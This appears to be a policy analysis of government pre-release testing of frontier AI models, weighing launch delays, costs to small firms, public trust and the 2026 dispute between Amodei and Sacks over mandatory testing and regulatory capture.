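A government review delays a launch only by the number of days it continues after the company has finished its own tests and launch preparations. A 30-day review that starts three weeks before a planned launch therefore adds nine days, and a review that ends before the planned launch adds none. American officials prefer to review nearly finished models, which leaves little time for the two kinds of work to overlap.

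Developers also hold models back by choice. When President Trump signed the order, Anthropic was still waiting for stronger safeguards before releasing its Mythos-class models more widely, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in November the company put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. That delay is longer than the government's review window.

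Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico in late June that the government had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*, 2026). Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were available to the public within two weeks, so the halt was short. Khan blamed it on officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. If he is right, a better-staffed testing institute would have caused less delay.

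### What a delay costs developers

Dean Ball, now at the Foundation for American Innovation, was the main staff author of America's AI Action Plan, according to his *Biography*. On 26 June 2026 he published 35 points on the government's treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Ball argues that a company earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window".

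Ball does not say in the passage how long that window lasts. If it lasted six months and the company earned the same amount each day, a 30-day delay would cost it about a sixth of its income from that period. But the loss would be that large only if rivals' launches still closed the window on the original date. If the same review delayed every competitor by 30 days, the window would open and close later and might be no shorter.

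Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models don't face the American review, so they could gain ground. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. If the review delayed every American model by 30 days, an eight-month lead in public releases would shrink to about seven months. The loss would not grow with each new model if developers kept working on the next one during the review.

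Ball also argues that restricting who may buy a model would discourage investment in AI data centres. Investors assume that American companies can sell to the whole world, and nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve 100 approved customers. This is a strong objection to the customer lists of June 2026, but it does not apply to a test that ends with a general release.

The effect on investors is harder to measure. In June, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the Fable 5 order had cut the chance of Anthropic selling shares to the public by 21 May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent. It expected the delay to come mainly from extra questions by financial regulators rather than weaker demand for the shares. Anthropic still published its prospectus in the autumn.

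The prospectus warns that government actions could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to the company's reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows that the company thought such harm was possible, but not how large it would be. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that OpenAI might also hesitate to launch its next model and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. OpenAI launched the model within weeks, though under limits it disliked.

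Much of the industry's complaint in June was about unpredictability. Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Steptoe, a law firm, noted that organisations could not apply to be among the roughly 20 that received GPT-5.6 first. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process". Companies can plan a launch much more easily around a 30-day review with published rules than around a letter that arrives on a Friday evening.

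Companies may have been unhappier with the arrangement than their public statements or silence suggested. Industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers because it might respond with export controls.

### Small companies and open models

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, argues that safety rules favour large developers. VandeHei and Allen report that he described the measures Anthropic proposed in November as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A fixed cost does weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If testing cost $5 million a year regardless of a company's size, it would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and half the revenue of one earning $10 million. Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet, a compliance firm, similarly told TechTarget that he thought larger companies would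 find the American review easier because they have more staff and more mature security programmes.

A law can avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by developers that had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The company earning $10 million would almost certainly be exempt.

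Sacks renewed his objection in October, when a bill that he said Anthropic had written was circulating in Congress. He warned that its threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A threshold based on computing power alone could do so. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so 10²⁵ calculations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If the bill kept Anthropic's thresholds for revenue and spending, however, most start-ups would still be exempt.

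Sacks also worries about the many small custom models that businesses build for their own use. A hospital that adapts a model to summarise patients' notes could hardly host evaluators permanently, and requiring it to do so would be wasteful. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting small models from testing would keep costs down but leave that danger unexamined.

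The American framework excludes open-weight models, which also gives their developers a commercial advantage because they can launch while competitors with closed models wait for review. Yet testing before release is more useful for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw them once the weights are public.

### Businesses that depend on new models

Most companies that use frontier AI connect somebody else's model to their customer service, fraud detection or software development rather than building their own. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, argues that a general delay usually leaves competition between such companies unchanged, because they all wait together.

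They see two exceptions. The first is when one bank becomes a trusted partner and gets a model a month before its competitors, because being chosen may matter more than the model itself. The second is when a developer plans to fix a security flaw in its next model. A 30-day hold then leaves customers with the flaw for another month, and small companies may have to divert engineers to work around it. A review meant to improve security could make it worse, unless the developer can release the fix separately.

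The harm from a delay also depends on the type of work. George Ng of GGWP, which makes content-moderation software, told TechTarget that most businesses would barely notice a delay because they already have highly capable models for reviewing documents and generating text. He expected more difficulty in cyber security and defence. OpenAI had the same concern about the limits on GPT-5.6. Attackers with another strong model would not have to wait for defenders to get access.

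Hayes and colleagues advise businesses not to promise customers features that need an unreleased model, and to design products so that they can switch suppliers. Designing for switching takes engineering time, but it also protects a business if a developer raises prices or has an outage, so testing is only one reason to do it.

### Is the added safety worth the delay?

The benefits and drawbacks of government testing vary too much between cases for a general answer. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent caused the public little disruption because OpenAI fixed the problem without withdrawing the product. The Fable 5 order was very disruptive because it cut off every customer over a jailbreak whose danger was disputed.

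A developer deciding alone would probably test too little, because testing delays its own release while many of the accidents harm other people. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the break-in and had no say in how carefully OpenAI prepared that test, yet it had to deal with the result. Liability can make the developer pay for some of the damage, but only after it happens and only up to what the company can afford.

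A review just before launch would not have prevented that incident. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the summer's cyberattacks happened during research and testing, before anybody outside the companies had access to the models. They want policymakers to oversee how companies conduct such research. This weakens the case for a long pause before release, since part of the danger comes earlier. It also suggests having evaluators work alongside developers during training, when they can find problems early enough that fixing them is less likely to delay the launch.

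### Does testing build the trust that adoption needs?

British ministers justify their testing institute partly by arguing that public trust will help AI spread. Surveys support only part of this argument. The University of Melbourne and KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. About two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so many people used it without trusting it. Distrust may still limit what they use it for, so that someone might let a chatbot draft a letter but not manage a pension.

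In an earlier survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG, published in 2023 and covering 17 countries, three-quarters of respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI systems that had assurance mechanisms, such as monitoring for accuracy and oversight by an independent board. This supports independent checking in general more than frontier testing in particular, because monitoring a model's accuracy is different from a government test of whether it can help build a weapon. People also may not act as they say they would in a survey.

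Business customers may care more about a formal test because they have to justify their purchases. Lisa Falzone of Athena Security, which sells AI security screening, told TechTarget that a federal review could become "a meaningful trust signal in procurement". Tyler Saltsman of EdgeRunner AI expected participation, though voluntary, to become a market requirement, especially for suppliers to government and critical infrastructure. These are only forecasts, and they come from people who sell security. TechTarget's comparison with SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how a company protects data, makes them more plausible, since many business customers now ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report.

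But a SOC 2 customer can read the auditor's report, usually under a confidentiality agreement, whereas the testing institutes keep most of their findings private. An AI supplier could tell a customer only that a government had examined its model, not how well the model did. CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek are more useful to a buyer, as Senator Budd pointed out.

The public can also trust a test more than it warrants. Horwitz cautioned against treating a government review as a guarantee, since cyber security reduces risk without eliminating it. The American review mainly covers hacking, so a school would be wrong to take it as approval for use with children. If a reviewed model then caused a scandal, people might trust the next review less.

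FedRAMP, the American programme for approving cloud services, is a good precedent for replacing many tests with one. It lets one federal agency reuse a security assessment done for another. A similar arrangement for AI would spare developers from answering the same questions in Washington, London and Brussels. The European code's exemption for models as safe as one already assessed is a small step in this direction.

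Governments are not yet ready to accept one another's test results because they set different thresholds, look for different dangers and run their tests differently. For now, a developer that sells worldwide can expect each new testing scheme to add work. Shared methods would have to improve before one government's result could replace the others.

### Do growth goals narrow the tests?

The British and American institutes both dropped subjects in 2025. The British institute dropped bias as a subject when it changed its name. In March, Will Knight of Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it sought from members of the American institute's consortium. He also reported that NIST had made reducing "ideological bias" a priority and dropped work on labelling AI-generated content. That July, the AI Action Plan told NIST to delete references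 to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risk.

The changes came as both governments were emphasising growth more, but that does not prove growth was the cause. A government that only wanted to help industry would have little reason to keep testing for biological weapons and hacking, since those tests can cause the most expensive delays. British ministers said their change was meant to focus on security, and the American deletions follow the administration's political objections to particular subjects. CAISI still tests Chinese models for political bias.

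The clearest link between growth and testing is the American institute's duty to oppose burdensome foreign regulation. This duty gives staff a reason to choose safer subjects or publish less when they know a foreign regulator may use their results, though there appears to be no public evidence that this has happened.

Defenders of a narrow remit can argue that government institutes should focus on tests that need secret information only governments have. Universities can study whether a model treats job applicants unfairly without such information, and existing regulators already have powers over discrimination. An institute with a budget as small as the American one would do poor work if it tried to test everything.

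This reply is convincing for unfair hiring, which depends heavily on how an employer uses a model and who applies, so testers can examine it best after the employer has installed the system. It is less convincing for harms that come from the model's own behaviour, such as encouraging a distressed user to hurt themselves. Outsiders with access to the model could test for these harms before launch, but the institute may be the only independent body with that access. When it drops such a subject, checks before release may depend entirely on the developer.

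The British institute still does some of this work in its research on how AI influences people. The American institute's October guidance on agents suggests that a new danger can also widen an institute's remit again, although someone may already have been harmed by then.

### Amodei, Sacks and regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further than most of the industry in asking for compulsory tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 he wanted the government to require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. A framework that Anthropic (2026) published at the same time would also require companies to use external evaluators and disclose results and incidents.

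On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five elements for a law:

- risk assessments by developers
- testing and auditing
- evaluators based inside the companies
- speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors
- control over the pace at which the most advanced models improve.

According to VandeHei and Allen, the speed limit could require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or a release. Amodei defended mandatory rules, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He rejected a general pause in AI development because, in his view, it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive the world of great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI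 safely if they take enough care.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't. He had told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down if they were worried, without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on official approval. Sacks also told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

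The charge should be taken seriously because Amodei's company could benefit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but points out that Anthropic is winning the race he wants to slow. A law that slowed every company equally would tend to preserve the leader's position. A wait of 60 to 90 days would also protect the leader from being suddenly overtaken by a rival with one very strong model.

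On the other hand, Amodei's rules would restrict his own company first. Anthropic has some of the strongest models, so it would reach the testing thresholds and the waiting period before most competitors. If the wait applied only to models that advanced the frontier, followers could catch up while Anthropic waited. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that tighter Western regulation could let rivals elsewhere innovate and grow faster. This suggests that the company does not expect only to gain from regulation.

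Sacks's liability proposal has the advantage of not delaying launches. The European Union will apply strict liability to software, including AI, from 9 December 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless. Liability would work best for harms that are common, easy to trace and small enough for a company to pay for. It would do much less about an attack that disabled a country's hospitals, because no developer could fully compensate the victims. Independent test results would help a court decide what a company knew, so a government could use both testing and liability.

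Commercial interest affects most positions in this dispute, including those of people who do not build models.

| Who | Position | Interest that it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Compulsory tests and government power to block a model | Anthropic can afford the tests, and its American rivals would face the same limits |
| OpenAI | Federal rules that override state laws | One set of rules costs less to follow than many |
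| Sacks | Product liability instead of approval | He co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups |
| Business Software Alliance | A voluntary, phased review | Its members can decline to take part or object to the terms |
| Software & Information Industry Association | A formal process instead of one-off decisions | Predictable rules make launches easier to plan |
| Ball | No licensing under unwritten requirements | He advises METR and another evaluation body, which could benefit from demand for independent tests |

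Because companies have an interest in how they are regulated, a company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is good and stronger evidence that the company finds the rule acceptable. The Business Software Alliance could still be right that voluntary review produces better cooperation, and Amodei could still be right that only a law will bind a reluctant rival.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. That description fits Sacks's response better than those of other developers. On the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans and for companies to prove their safeguards before each new step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global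 agreement that humans must always control AI. Neither statement committed its company to Amodei's five elements, and companies can more easily support general limits than a specific test that could stop their next product.

Some outside critics want public officials to have more expertise before they take on these decisions. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that Congress should create a new expert agency and stop relying on laws written for other industries. The Fable 5 order, which used export controls to settle a dispute about a jailbreak, illustrates their complaint. But a new agency would take time to hire staff, and it could delay releases if it began reviewing models before it had enough staff.

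In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the prospects for legislation to improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees Trump's veto as a reason for Congress to pass light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Whether a testing requirement would count as light depends on details such as its deadline, the companies it exempts and whether officials can block a model.
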